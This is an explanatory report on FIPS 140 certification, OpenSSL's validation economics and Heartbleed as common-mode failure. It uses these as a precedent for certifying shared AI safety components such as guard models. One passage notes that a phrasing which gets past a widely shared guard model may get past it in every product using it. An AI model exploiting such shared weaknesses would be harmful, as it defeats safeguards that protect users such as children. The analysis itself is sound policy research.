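# FIPS-validated cryptographic modules, OpenSSL and Heartbleed as a precedent for certifying shared AI safety components

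## Cryptographic modules, OpenSSL and the claim under test

FIPS 140 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a computer system's encryption. When a federal agency encrypts data, it must use a module that has passed an official review against this standard. The review is slow and expensive, and many vendors have passed it using code from one free project, OpenSSL. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let strangers read pieces of a server's memory over the internet, and the operators of a large part of the web had to repair their systems at the same time. People often tell these facts as one story, in which official certification led everyone to rely on the same code. The story matters for AI because developers of AI systems also share safety components, and one way to govern those components is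 to certify them.

### Cryptographic libraries and TLS

A cryptographic library is reusable code that other programs call to encrypt data, sign data and generate keys. For example, a payroll program passes salary data and a key to the library and gets scrambled data back, so the payroll programmer does not write the encryption code.

One of the most common uses of such a library is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects web and other internet connections. When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", it and the server exchange a fixed sequence of messages to agree on keys and let the browser check that it has reached the right server. Both sides then encrypt everything that follows. TLS replaced an older protocol called SSL, which gave OpenSSL its name.

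Most developers reuse a library because cryptographic code is hard to write and its mistakes are hard to notice. A program that picks its keys from too small a range still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the flaw. A home-made version of TLS would also have to work with every browser and server already in use. *Case Study* (Wheeler, 2013), an Institute for Defense Analyses history of one OpenSSL validation, reports that the developers of a US military medical supply system chose OpenSSL in 2001 because it was technically efficient and because they did not want to spend limited funds on an expensive proprietary product. Replacing a shared module is even more work when the product must meet FIPS 140, because the firm takes on the code, the laboratory work and the maintenance (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*).

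Customers often cannot see which library a product contains. If a manufacturer builds OpenSSL into the program, updating the separate copy on the customer's machine does not update the product. According to Hurst, a single program can even contain several versions of OpenSSL, each used by different parts of the program.

### OpenSSL and its layers

OpenSSL grew out of SSLeay, a library that Eric Young and Tim Hudson began in 1995. Their work on it effectively stopped around December 1998, when both joined RSA Security. Other programmers who wanted to keep an open-source library going took over the code and released the first version of OpenSSL, 0.9.1c, on 23 December 1998.

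The software has three layers, and much of the argument about Heartbleed turns on which layer a given fact concerns.

The TLS code is in a library called libssl, which handles the messages that browsers and servers exchange. Libssl depends on another library, libcrypto, for its cryptography, as OpenSSL's *ossl-guide-libssl-introduction* (2025) explains. Libcrypto is a general cryptographic library that provides encryption, digital signatures and hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. It also contains much non-cryptographic code, such as routines for reading and writing data, which OpenSSL's *ossl-guide-libraries-introduction* lists among libcrypto's supporting functions.

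The FIPS module is separate from the full OpenSSL library and much smaller, at about one-sixth its size in 2013. Wheeler says it contains only OpenSSL's mature and especially important capabilities. Its makers designed it to work with OpenSSL, so that a product already using the library could switch to validated cryptography with little effort. In notes still online in 2016, the OpenSSL project told users that "OpenSSL itself is not validated, and never will be".

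Suppose a browser connects to a government website that runs OpenSSL with the FIPS module switched on. The browser's first message goes to libssl, which reads and interprets it and prepares a reply. When libssl needs to sign or encrypt something, it calls libcrypto, which passes the job to the FIPS module. The module does the arithmetic and returns the result. The certificate covers only the module, so it doesn't cover the TLS code in libssl that reads whatever a stranger sends. The line between the code a certificate covers and the code around it is called the module boundary.

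Code inside that boundary is also updated less often than code outside it. NIST, the US standards institute, certified the 2012 module on the condition that users make no additions, deletions or alterations to the source files. In current versions of OpenSSL, the module is a "provider", which OpenSSL's *ossl-guide-introduction* describes as a component that supplies cryptographic algorithms to the rest of the software. Users may build the TLS code and everything else from the newest release, with all its security fixes, but they must build the FIPS provider exactly as its validation documents specify, which normally means from a different version. OpenSSL's *README FIPS* explains that the project cannot validate every minor release because the process takes too long.

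### FIPS 140 and the programme behind it

FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard. FIPS 140-2, which dates from May 2001, was in force when Heartbleed appeared. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out the scope of its successor, FIPS 140-3. The standard applies to all federal agencies that use cryptography to protect their information, and it covers modules that agencies run themselves or that contractors run for them. It has four levels of increasing strictness, and its requirements range from a module's interfaces and self-tests to its physical protection.

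NIST regards data that an agency encrypts with unvalidated software as unprotected plaintext, even if the software is excellent.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) decides which modules meet FIPS 140. NIST set it up with Canada in July 1995, and the Canadian partner is now the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Commercial laboratories test the modules, and the CMVP reviews their reports. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate confirming that a named version of a module meets FIPS 140. This confirmation is called "validation". Each certificate also names the operational environments, or platforms (combinations of processor and operating system), on which the laboratory tested the module. Certificates expire, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that those issued under FIPS 140-2 moved to the CMVP's historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies should not rely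 on a historical certificate for new purchases.

Official guidance does not fully settle what a buyer may conclude from a certificate. The Cyber Centre, the Canadian partner, assures buyers in *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that the vendor of a FIPS-validated product has implemented it correctly. NIST is more guarded about products that only contain a validated module, which are very common. The vendor may not call such a product validated, and the validation gives no assurance that the product uses the module properly.

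Opinions also differed on why anyone outside government would want the module. The OpenSSL project wrote in *FIPS Warnings and Cautions* that the only reason to use it is that a non-technical policy demands it. Wheeler, however, wrote that companies with no obligation to use validated software did so anyway to reduce their risks and help their marketing. He also thought that validating the module provided "some evidence that the full OpenSSL software works correctly", since the module's code came from the full library. If buyers reasoned the same way, the certificate may have increased their trust in code that no laboratory had tested under the programme.

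### Common-mode failure and AI safety components

A common-mode failure happens when one cause makes many systems fail together because they share a part. Ten servers in one room may each be reliable, but if they depend on a single cooling unit, its breakdown stops all ten. Software systems can fail this way without any physical link. If a thousand companies run the same library, they all have its flaws, and an attacker who learns to exploit one can repeat the attack against all of them.

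Daniel Geer, then chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, the investment partner of the US intelligence agencies, applied the term to Heartbleed in *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, a Lawfare article published while the bug was still in the news. He quoted a NIST definition that calls a design fault in redundant copies of the same software a "more insidious" source of such failures than a shared power supply. He wrote that OpenSSL's deployment was "not wide enough to be called an Internet-scale monoculture", but that the costs were still substantial.

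An AI safety component is a reusable part meant to make an AI system safer. The clearest example is a guard model, which screens another model's inputs or outputs for prohibited content. A company that runs a homework helper for children might use a ready-made guard model to check every answer before a child sees it, much as a web developer uses a ready-made library to handle TLS. If many companies use the same guard model, a phrasing that gets past it in one product may get past it in all of them.

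### The popular account, taken apart

The usual telling runs these ideas together. Separated, it contains three claims about cryptography and a fourth step that carries them over to AI:

1. The cost of validation pushed vendors onto a few modules.
2. Sharing those modules concentrated risk.
3. Heartbleed was the result.
4. Certifying and sharing AI safety components would lead to the same kind of failure.

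Each of these could be true while the next is false, and the people who supplied them did not connect them. Wheeler wrote in August 2013, eight months before Heartbleed, and presented many sponsors sharing one validation as a success for others to copy. Geer wrote after the bug came out and did not mention FIPS 140. In his Lawfare essay he offered other explanations: internet standards with more options than any one person can know, too little money for reviewing open-source code, and wide deployment in critical places with no plan for repair.

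The evidence on whether cost drove vendors to share code is in project and market records, which show what a validation cost, how long it took, who paid and how many certificates rest on the same code. Cost could plausibly have had this effect because the government required validation but provided no money for it, assuming that suppliers would pay and then raise their prices, which a free library cannot do. Each organisation that needed a validated OpenSSL therefore waited for another to pay, and once somebody had paid, everyone else had good reason to use the result. Delay also gives vendors a reason to share validated code. OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025 with new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and the certificate for its FIPS module followed in November 2026, about 19 months later by Hurst's reckoning.

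It is hard to count how many validated modules share OpenSSL code. Wheeler relayed a report that most FIPS validations in 2013 derived from OpenSSL, but he gave no figures. The certificate list alone does not settle the question, because a vendor can obtain a rebranded validation, which is a separate certificate in its own name for a copy of an existing module. Hurst counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 in December 2026, and the number of independently written modules behind them must be smaller. The evidence must also show whether developers chose OpenSSL for its certificate or for other reasons. The military developers of 2001 chose the library for its efficiency and price, and sponsored its validation only afterwards.

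The record of flaws is the most direct evidence for the claim that sharing concentrated risk. Every publicly known vulnerability gets an identifier called a CVE, and OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* sorts the project's recent CVEs by whether they affect the validated module. Mathematical models can add what such lists leave out, such as how much damage one flaw does when most systems share a component compared with when few do. Experiments can also add to the lists by having separate teams write the same program and counting the faults their versions share, because using different versions gives no protection against faults they all have.

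It also matters which code people share. Ryan Hurst assembled the public validation records into a searchable collection and found the same outside components around many validated modules, as he reported in Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*. His example was U-Boot, a program that starts up a device and sometimes checks its software before running it. Researchers at the security firm Binarly, which Hurst advises, had found flaws in how U-Boot handles that check. The flaws were in the ordinary code that prepares data for the cryptography, and the cryptography itself was sound. This kind of concentration can develop around certified modules whether or not certification contributes to it.

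The claim about Heartbleed is causal, so it needs a link between the certificate and the bug. Heartbleed was a flaw in the TLS code, outside the module boundary, so validation could only have contributed indirectly. The certificate may have drawn vendors to OpenSSL as a whole, including its TLS code, or validation may have taken money and attention that the TLS code needed. Alternatively, the affected websites might have run OpenSSL anyway, because it was free and came with their operating systems. Internet scans from 2014 show which servers were vulnerable, and comparisons with other periods and with uncertified software help show whether such bugs spread just as far without a certificate.

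Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on how similar AI safety components are to cryptographic modules. A laboratory can check an encryption routine against known answers, because a given key and input must always produce the same output. For a guard model, people may disagree about the right answer, and its makers may retrain it long before a slow review finishes. The evidence on how similar the two cases are comes mainly from the documents of the schemes that test AI safety components, which show what testers measure, which version their result applies to and how many products then rely on it.

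## What the rules say a certificate covers

A FIPS 140 certificate covers named versions of one module, on the platforms where a laboratory tested them and with the settings the module's documentation requires. The vendor draws the module boundary and so decides how much of a product the certificate covers.

### The steps of a validation

Validation starts with drawing a boundary around the module. For a software library, the boundary may enclose only the cryptographic code, as it does for OpenSSL's FIPS module. For a network appliance, it may be the outer case of the whole device. The programme's rulebook, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), has instructions for modules that contain fans, power supplies and hard disks. The usual statement that Heartbleed lay outside the validated module is true of OpenSSL's own module and of products built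 on it, but if a vendor validated an entire appliance, the TLS code in its firmware could lie inside the boundary.

The vendor also writes the security policy, a public document that describes the module's functions and how operators must run it. The vendor then hires a commercial laboratory that the US government has accredited for this work, and either hands over the module or prepares it for testing at the vendor's own site.

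The laboratory then checks each algorithm against known answers. AES, the standard US encryption algorithm, fails if a single bit of its output is wrong. NIST does not accept algorithm test results from an emulator, a program that only imitates the module.

Testers can't use known answers to check whether keys are hard to guess, because a good key has no expected value to compare it with. So the CMVP separately validates entropy sources, the parts of a system that collect unpredictable noise for making keys. The applicant submits samples of the source's output and a report on how it works, and two CMVP reviewers check the documents. The source then gets its own certificate. If the owner marks it "open for reuse", any vendor may use the source in its own module without asking permission. The rules therefore allow vendors to share parts of a module as well as whole modules.

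The laboratory also tests the module as a whole. The international standard behind FIPS 140-3 breaks its requirements into assertions, statements that must be true of a module at a given level. A companion standard describes how to check each one. For example, a tester makes one of the module's self-tests fail and confirms that the module stops outputting data. When the tester finds a problem, the vendor corrects it and resubmits.

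Laboratories have a commercial reason to be lenient because vendors pay them, but a system of penalty points discourages leniency. According to NIST, a laboratory may receive five points if someone discovers a security flaw in a module it submitted, and the CMVP recommends suspending the laboratory's accreditation if it accumulates 12 points within two years.

The CMVP's reviewers work from the laboratory's report. After NIST collects its fee, the report waits in a public queue under the heading "pending review". It moves to "review" when a reviewer starts on it, and then to "comment resolution", when the laboratory answers the reviewers' comments. In "finalization", the CMVP confirms the details before it posts the certificate. One Amazon module reached finalization in June 2026 after 377 days in the queue, 48 of them in review and comment resolution, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on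 sec-certs, a site that tracks the queue.

Rulebooks are good evidence of what vendors, laboratories and reviewers had to do, but not of how well they did it. Practice can also differ from the written rules. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to the detailed guidance, records that in April 2026 NIST deleted two sentences on entropy sources that reviewers had not been applying, and wrote down some justifications that reviewers had always demanded. NIST also changes the guidance often, and had revised it four times in 2026 by late November.

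### The four security levels

The standard sets requirements in 11 areas, and in each area they become stricter from level 1 to level 4.

At level 1, the basic level, the module must use approved algorithms, test itself and meet the other minimum requirements, but it needs no special physical protection. Most of the requirements added at higher levels concern people who can log in to the module or physically handle it. At level 2, operators must authenticate themselves, at least by role, and a hardware module must show visible signs of tampering. Level 3 requires the module to identify individual operators, and hardware must resist intrusion and erase its keys if someone opens it. Level 4 has the strictest physical requirements, including protection against extreme temperatures and voltages that an attacker might use to make the device malfunction.

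A module must reach at least level 1 in every area that applies to it. Physical security does not apply to a software-only module because it has no case to protect.

A higher level therefore does not mean that the code has fewer programming errors. A level 3 device may resist physical tampering and still mishandle a malformed message, and a level 1 software library may contain better code.

### What a certificate names

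Certificate 5581, which NIST and the Cyber Centre issued for the Go Cryptographic Module, is a typical recent example. The module is a library that supplies cryptography to programs written in Go. The certificate gives the module an overall level of 1, lists its approved algorithms with the number of the test each one passed, and expires on 12 November 2031.

The certificate also carries a caveat, which begins "When operated in approved mode". Approved mode is the configuration in which a module provides its approved security functions, and the certificate does not cover a program that runs the module outside that mode. The caveat also gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. If an application loads a weak key, the module will still encrypt correctly with it.

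Buyers do not always use the required settings. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) relays a claim from a sales engineer at a large maker of hardware security modules, the dedicated devices that store and use keys. The engineer said over 90% of customers who buy the FIPS-enabled devices run them with FIPS mode off. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but a list of certificates could not show how many customers do this.

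A certificate also covers only specific versions. Hurst notes that certificate 5586, for the new OpenSSL FIPS provider, applies to version 3.5.9. If the project released version 3.5.10, the certificate would not cover it until the CMVP added that version.

The rules are looser about platforms. If the source code doesn't change, a vendor or user may move a level 1 software module to another compatible operating system and still call it compliant. However, the CMVP "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" on a platform that the certificate doesn't list. An operator can therefore comply with FIPS 140 on a system where no accredited laboratory has run the module.

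### What a certificate leaves out

The largest omission from a certificate is everything outside the module's boundary. 808bits lists the application that calls the module, the access controls around it, the key management policy and the people who hold the operator cards. In a product that uses OpenSSL's module, libssl is also outside the boundary, as is the code that reads digital certificates and other files before passing data to the module.

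Much of the code outside the module handles data from strangers, which makes memory-safety bugs especially dangerous there. In such a bug, a program reads or writes memory beyond the area it should be using, and an attacker may be able to trigger it by sending a message with a false length. The laboratory tests the module against the FIPS requirements, so a memory-safety bug in libssl, which is outside the module, does not stop the module from passing.

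Even inside the boundary, the requirements have gaps. One of the 11 areas, non-invasive security, covers protection against attackers who learn a key by measuring a device from outside, for example by tracking its power use. NIST marks this area "not applicable" by default because it has not yet set requirements for it. A vendor may still claim protection against such attacks, which the laboratory then examines under a separate heading.

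A certificate also does not make a product eligible for federal purchase. NIST warned in 2018 (*Archived Notices*) that the CMVP would validate modules from any company, including companies that a new law barred agencies from doing business with.

### Changing a validated module

A certificate covers only the versions it names, so it would soon be useless if every software change meant starting validation again. The NIST manual therefore defines 12 types of submission. The seven below matter most for shared software.

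| Submission | Purpose | Code changes allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full submission | Validate a new module, or one with changes too large for the other routes | Any | New certificate and new expiry date |
| Update | Make moderate security changes | Less than 30% in each security category | New certificate and new expiry date |
| CVE | Repair a publicly listed flaw | The repair and whatever it directly requires | Same certificate and expiry date |
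| Non-security-relevant | Make changes that do not affect the FIPS requirements | Only such changes | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Operational environment update | Add a tested platform | Only what the platform needs | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Vendor-affirmed environment | Add an untested platform | None | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Rebrand | Put another vendor's name on an existing module | Names, logos and similar details | New certificate with the original expiry date |

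The other five cover corrections to paperwork, newly testable algorithms, retired algorithms, moves from one chip to another and changes to a physical enclosure.

The 30% limit on an update applies separately to each category, such as algorithms, self-tests or approved services. If a module offers ten approved services and the vendor changes two of them, that category has changed by 20%. An update must also meet all the latest guidance, but a CVE submission is largely exempt from guidance issued after the original validation, so a vendor can use one to repair a flaw without having to modernise the whole module.

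For a rebranded validation, the laboratory must confirm that the copy is identical to the original. The original vendor must give written permission and state who controls the code and who is responsible for updating it. The new vendor may not fix even a minor bug as part of the rebranding, so the copy starts with all the original's flaws.

### When a flaw lies inside the boundary

Suppose a federal agency's benefits website uses version 3.0 of a validated software module. A researcher finds that the module reads past the end of a block of memory when it receives a malformed key. The vendor fixes the bug within a day and releases version 3.0.1, but the certificate still lists only version 3.0.

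The agency cannot repair its own copy without losing the validation, because any modification by a user voids it. NIST requires vendors to watch the US government's vulnerability database and deal with security-relevant CVEs inside the boundary, even after validation, and the CMVP may revoke the certificates of vendors that don't. When the CMVP learns of a flaw, it investigates with its Canadian partner and the laboratory, then decides whether to revoke the validation, add a caveat or do nothing. If the vendor reported the flaw and proposed a credible schedule for repairing it, the CMVP may leave the certificate active in the meantime.

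In this example, the vendor would make a CVE submission. The laboratory checks that the security changes only repair the flaw and its direct consequences, tests the requirements that the repair affects, and runs a short set of standard tests. If the repair alters an algorithm, the laboratory may also have to repeat the known-answer tests. Once the CMVP accepts the result, it adds 3.0.1 to the certificate and normally removes 3.0.

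Until then, the certificate covers the flawed version and not the repaired one. Once it covers the repaired version instead, an agency that has carefully stayed on 3.0 is running unvalidated cryptography.

During the wait, the agency has several options, each with a drawback:

- It can keep 3.0 and reduce the danger, perhaps by switching off the affected function or filtering out malformed keys. If the vendor shows that rules in the security policy deal with the flaw, the CMVP may let 3.0 stay on the certificate.
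- It can install 3.0.1 at once. This removes the flaw, but on paper the agency then has no encryption.
- It can move to a different validated module, if the product supports one. Hurst points out that a customer may have no source code and no supported way to change the module, and must then wait for the manufacturer.
- It can take the website offline.

The manual gives vendors a shorter process for validating a patch, but it does not let users count the patched build as validated while the submission is pending. An agency that puts security first may therefore have to break the rule by running the patched build before it is validated. *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that the CMVP waived its fee for CVE submissions under FIPS 140-2 to encourage vendors to patch. NIST now charges for these submissions under FIPS 140-3.

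A CVE submission updates only one certificate, so if 20 vendors hold rebranded validations of the same module, a single flaw can lead to 21 submissions, counting the original module's. Some vendors may act months after others, and until they do, their customers will either stay on the flawed version or run an unvalidated one.

The rule on patched modules doesn't apply to flaws outside the module's boundary. Heartbleed was outside the boundary of OpenSSL's FIPS module, so the rule gave the module's users no reason to delay the fix. The rule did apply to a vendor whose boundary enclosed a whole appliance, because new firmware meant a new version of the validated module.

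### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

A certificate can also lose its standing while the code stays the same. The CMVP can mark a module "revoked", which means agencies may no longer use it, or "historical", which means each agency judges the risk of continuing to use it.

Certificates normally become historical when they expire, but there are other causes. In December 2017 NIST announced that every active validation with an older method of encrypting keys would move to the historical list at the end of the month. NIST said vendors could update an affected module's certificate and security policy without changing the module. A certificate can also become historical because the module contains or depends on another module whose certificate has become historical, so one expiry can affect the standing of many products.

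The largest such move, which Ivezic reported on 21 September 2026, included all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates. The official count is hard to reconcile with this. NIST and the Cyber Centre's description of the programme, last reviewed in November 2026, still gives more than 1,000 active modules, while Hurst's collection held 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December. The official number may be out of date, or the two counts may use different rules.

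The FIPS 140-2 sunset mainly affects new purchases. NIST and the Cyber Centre announced well in advance that agencies may keep FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems and should continue to use them until FIPS 140-3 replacements are available. Defence contractors have less freedom to keep old modules. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Jeremy Allison, an engineer at the Linux company CIQ, warned customers who might need new software that a historical certificate weakens a contractor's evidence in a security audit. Other certification schemes that rely on FIPS 140 also had to adjust. In June 2026 the US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, issued interim guidance for systems that still contained FIPS 140-2 modules (EAC, 2026).

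The change also reduced the choice of modules for new systems. The shortage is worst for buyers who need encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Hurst found that only 23 of the 854 records covered either of the two main new algorithms. A mass expiry could therefore leave buyers relying on fewer modules, at least until more vendors complete their validations.

### Automating the review

As a temporary measure to shorten its queue, the CMVP issues interim validations that last two years instead of five. NIST says that for these validations, the CMVP relies more on the laboratory's submission and does less checking of its own.

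NIST's longer-term answer is automation. A March white paper (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project to build tools that organisations could use to test their products against FIPS 140-3 and send the results directly to NIST. People from NIST and its contractors wrote the paper with others from a testing laboratory and from Cisco and Amazon, which sell products that need validation. Involving the laboratory and the companies should make the tools more practical, but it also gives companies under review a part in designing the review.

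The project is still in transition. A demonstration server was running by May 2025, and NIST planned to present an adoption roadmap at a conference in April 2026, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*. The security news site ThreatCluster reported that NIST then took comments until 1 June on a draft guide to the new system, under which laboratories would submit test evidence in a structured form that software can check.

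The most harmful effect of the present rules is the period in which a patched build has no validation. Faster reviews would shorten that period but would not move the module boundary.

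## Project and market records: what validation cost and who shared it

The records of OpenSSL's validations show that validation was expensive and that many vendors shared the result. They are less clear about whether validation led vendors to adopt OpenSSL, because the sponsors we know most about were using it before they needed a certificate for it.

### The first validations

The military medical supply programme that chose OpenSSL in 2001 was also the first to sponsor its validation. It hired the Open Source Software Institute to coordinate the programmers, the corporate sponsors and the testing laboratory. Steve Marquess led the technical work and remained involved in OpenSSL's validations for more than a decade.

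The CMVP usually validated hardware and compiled programs, but OpenSSL's sponsors wanted it to validate source code that users would compile themselves. According to Wheeler, validation typically took less than a year, but this one took far longer. The CMVP issued a certificate on 19 January 2006 and withdrew it four days later. It issued another, #642, on 21 March, but then listed it as "not available", so agencies could not rely on it. It issued a usable certificate, #733, on 6 February 2007.

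NIST would not explain why it had withdrawn #642. Route Fifty's *Open Source encryption module loses FIPS certification* (2006) reported that the trouble began with questions about how the module interacted with software outside it. OpenSSL's module boundary was therefore already in dispute eight years before Heartbleed. John Weathersby, the institute's director, said companies with competing proprietary products had challenged the module, and that public source code made it easier for them to "pick us apart". He had an interest in saying so, but Wheeler also mentions challenges from competing vendors. Those vendors had sales to lose, since a defence official estimated that OpenSSL could save the medical programme alone hundreds of thousands of dollars.

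### Who would pay for certificate #1747

By 2010 the validated module, built from an old version of OpenSSL, was out of date. Many users wanted one that ran on Android and supported the newest version of TLS, but none of them wanted to pay for it.

Suppose a validation costs $300,000 and ten companies would each gain $100,000 from it. Together they would gain $1 million, but no company can justify paying the full cost alone, and each does best if the others pay. OpenSSL was free, so the project could not pass the cost on to its users.

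Marquess had co-founded the OpenSSL Software Foundation, a for-profit company, in 2009 to sell support and consulting for the free library. He tried to break the standoff by asking the interested organisations to pool their money. A few offered small sums, often for a limited time, so it was hard to gather enough at once.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ended the standoff by agreeing to pay the expected cost of a full validation on two platforms, both running Android 2.2. It had built prototype Android software that contained a recent version of OpenSSL, and the software could not get through military procurement without a validated module. Marquess later told Wheeler that without this money the validation "would never have even started".

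Other sponsors joined after DARPA committed, because they now had to pay only for what they wanted to add. One paid to add Windows 7. Opengear, a commercial firm, paid to add a small version of Linux that it used in its products. The validation eventually had more than 12 sponsors, four of them US government agencies.

Each addition could delay everyone else. The foundation had planned to finish in 12 months, but the validation took almost 18, from 4 January 2011 until the CMVP awarded certificate #1747 on 27 June 2012. A few algorithms that the developers added late took only a month to write but caused at least three months of the delay. The delay was critical for one sponsor because it held up a government deployment. It mattered less to Opengear, which mainly wanted the certificate to increase its own and its customers' confidence in the software.

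The certificate continued to gain platforms after it was awarded, and covered 63 by 30 August 2013. By then, at least half the original sponsors were paying for further work. The sec-certs page *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* lists 11 update dates for the certificate in 2013.

Platforms were much easier to fund than the original validation. Marquess wrote in *End of the line for the OpenSSL FIPS Object Module?* (2015), a message to the OpenSSL mailing list, that he always reminded prospective sponsors that someone else might pay for their platform if they waited. Most paid anyway because pending sales easily justified the expense. The free-rider problem was therefore worst for the initial validation of the code, which everybody needed.

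### The platform dispute of 2015

The foundation took a loss on the initial validation and expected to recover it from later platform additions. That plan depended on the CMVP continuing to accept additions to one certificate.

In early 2015 the CMVP refused to add new platforms to the certificate until OpenSSL changed the existing entries for platforms that ran inside virtual machines. It wanted these entries to name the version of the hypervisor, the software that lets one computer run several virtual ones.

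This seemingly small correction could hurt vendors who had already sold products. A company's contract might promise an agency that its encryption is validated for Linux on "VMware ESX". If the certificate changed to "VMware ESX 5.1", the company might be in breach. If OpenSSL refused to make the change, another company waiting for a new platform couldn't make its own sale. In February, Marquess announced that no new platforms could be added to #1747 and that the dispute had wrecked the "already marginal economics" of a successor.

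In March the project found a workaround, which Marquess described in *FIPS 140-2 hostage rescue underway* (2015). The single validation became three, all for essentially the same module, so that new platforms could be added to a certificate without the disputed entries. In June the CMVP deleted 16 platforms from #1747. Fourteen were among the disputed virtual machines, and Marquess guessed that the other two were deleted by accident. In *FIPS 140-2 hostages executed* (2015), he told users that anyone using the module on those 16 platforms now had an unvalidated module, although the code had not changed. A security policy from 2016 lists nine of the 14 again, with the hypervisor named more precisely, but not the other five.

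A dispute about the wording of one certificate affected several unrelated vendors because they all relied on it. This was a common-mode failure, though it involved no software bug.

The dispute also damaged the business that paid for the certificate. By December, Marquess (2015) wrote in *FIPS 140-2 X9.31 RNG transition expenses* that the open-source validation work had gone "from economically marginal to unsustainable". The CMVP had just told vendors to revise the documents of many older validations by the end of January 2016 or lose their listings. The laboratory wanted $1,250 to update the three OpenSSL certificates. Hundreds of vendors used the module at the time, and Marquess asked corporate users to pay the laboratory directly rather than take the money from the company's remaining cash or his own retirement savings.

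Another cost of pooling became clear when the CMVP decided that validations would expire after five years without an update. By early 2016 the foundation's module had more than 120 platforms, and Marquess estimated that if an update forced a retest on all of them, the bill would exceed $800,000, or roughly $6,700 per platform. He concluded that the pooled model was dead. The estimate was his own, made while he was arguing that the CMVP's policies were ruinous, but whatever the exact figure, every new platform made the certificate more expensive to renew as well as useful to more people.

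The code lasted for some time after that verdict. The OpenSSL wiki's *FIPS modules* counted more than 200 tested platforms across the three certificates and the copies that other vendors had validated. Certificate #1747 eventually became historical because of another rule change. NIST's *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* gives the reason as "186-2 transition", which refers to an outdated version of the digital signature standard.

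### The search for a new sponsor

OpenSSL 1.1 made a new module urgent. The developers had restructured the library so much that the old module worked only with versions 1.0.1 and 1.0.2. To use OpenSSL with a validated module, agencies had to stay on older TLS code. In July 2016, Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* noted that using the newer, more secure version in federal systems would be against the law.

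In OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* (2015), Marquess estimated that a new open-source validation would cost about a third of a million dollars, with "huge uncertainty", and take two years or more. Several companies were willing to pay, but they wanted a private validation first. He nearly accepted a deal that would have given the funders exclusive use for a limited period, but backed out because he doubted that the CMVP would approve an open validation afterwards.

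That history complicates the claim that cost pushed vendors to share. Marquess wrote that proprietary validations were relatively easy, "even when the code is exactly the same". Only five of more than 2,400 validations had been open-source, and each had a government agency among its main sponsors. A vendor could copy the same code and get a certificate only for itself for much less than a certificate that everyone could use.

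SafeLogic, a small company that sells validated encryption, agreed in July 2016 to fund an open validation on unusually generous terms. OpenSSL would own the module and the certificate, and no one, including SafeLogic, could use the module early. In OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* (2016), Marquess explained that SafeLogic hoped to benefit because many vendors would build products on the module, few of them would want to go through validation themselves, and SafeLogic would know the module better than any competitor.

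SafeLogic withdrew about a year later. Marquess (2017) wrote in *FIPS 140-2* that the effort had been a strain for a company of its size. Oracle remained a sponsor, but Marquess was still looking for more money. When SafeLogic left, more than four years had passed since the first appeal for sponsors, soon after the 2012 award, and the developers had a plan but no code. The new module eventually came with OpenSSL 3.0, and by March 2023 it had a certificate, #4282.

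### Rebranded validations

Many vendors got their own certificate for OpenSSL's code. In the older form of rebranding, the vendor compiled the validated source code, gave the result a name such as "Acme Corp. Crypto Module 1.0" and had a laboratory validate it separately. Before #1747 existed, Marquess explained this to a prospective customer and said the foundation had offered a package for two uncomplicated platforms at $30,000, less than a tenth of what he later expected a new open-source validation to cost.

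By his account, vendors bought one for several reasons. Some wanted a certificate with their name on it for marketing. Others needed level 2, while OpenSSL's own certificate was for level 1. Many also wanted to appear on the CMVP's public list of validations in progress, because that could help them complete a government sale before the certificate arrived. Only vendors that had signed a contract for their own validation could get on the list.

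The business attracted competitors. When the foundation halted its rebranding programme in 2013, SafeLogic co-founder Higaki used *Farewell, Private Label* (2013) to promote his company's CryptoComply, which already had a certificate, as a replacement for OpenSSL's libcrypto. He also wrote that the foundation had no plans for more validations of its own, though it did keep adding platforms to #1747.

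Today rebranding mostly means putting a new name on an existing certificate. OpenSSL gave customers who paid for premium support one free rebranding a year (OpenSSL, 2023). The copy initially covers the same platforms as the original, and its owner may not rebrand it for anyone else. The first three copies of certificate #4282 arrived in June 2023, and their owners could then pay the laboratory to add platforms or make other changes (OpenSSL, 2023). Bouncy Castle, which supplies modules for Java and .NET, sells the same service and tells customers that it spares them most of the paperwork and delay of a new validation.

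In the 2025 talk *Leveraging OpenSSL*, Reznik, a member of Red Hat's compliance staff, told vendors they could use a module already on the CMVP's list without rebranding it if the hardware matched. He still recommended rebranding as a fast way into regulated markets. Red Hat offered to let vendors rebrand its OpenSSL module for free if they ran it on a Red Hat product, though they would still have to pay the laboratory.

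Some companies want their own certificate so they can repair the module themselves. Chainguard, which sells ready-to-run software packages called container images, obtained certificate #5132 for a module from OpenSSL 3.4.0. In *Owning the boundary*, Ledkov and Hubbard told customers that the company could now fix flaws inside the module without waiting for anyone else. This is a sales argument, but it fits the rules, because only a certificate's holder can arrange for it to cover a repaired version.

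Rebranding protects a vendor from problems with another company's paperwork, such as the deletions of 2015, but not from a flaw in the shared code. If a market had 50 certificates for one module, it would look diverse on the CMVP's list, but a single flaw could still cause all the products using that module to fail at once.

### What a validation costs now

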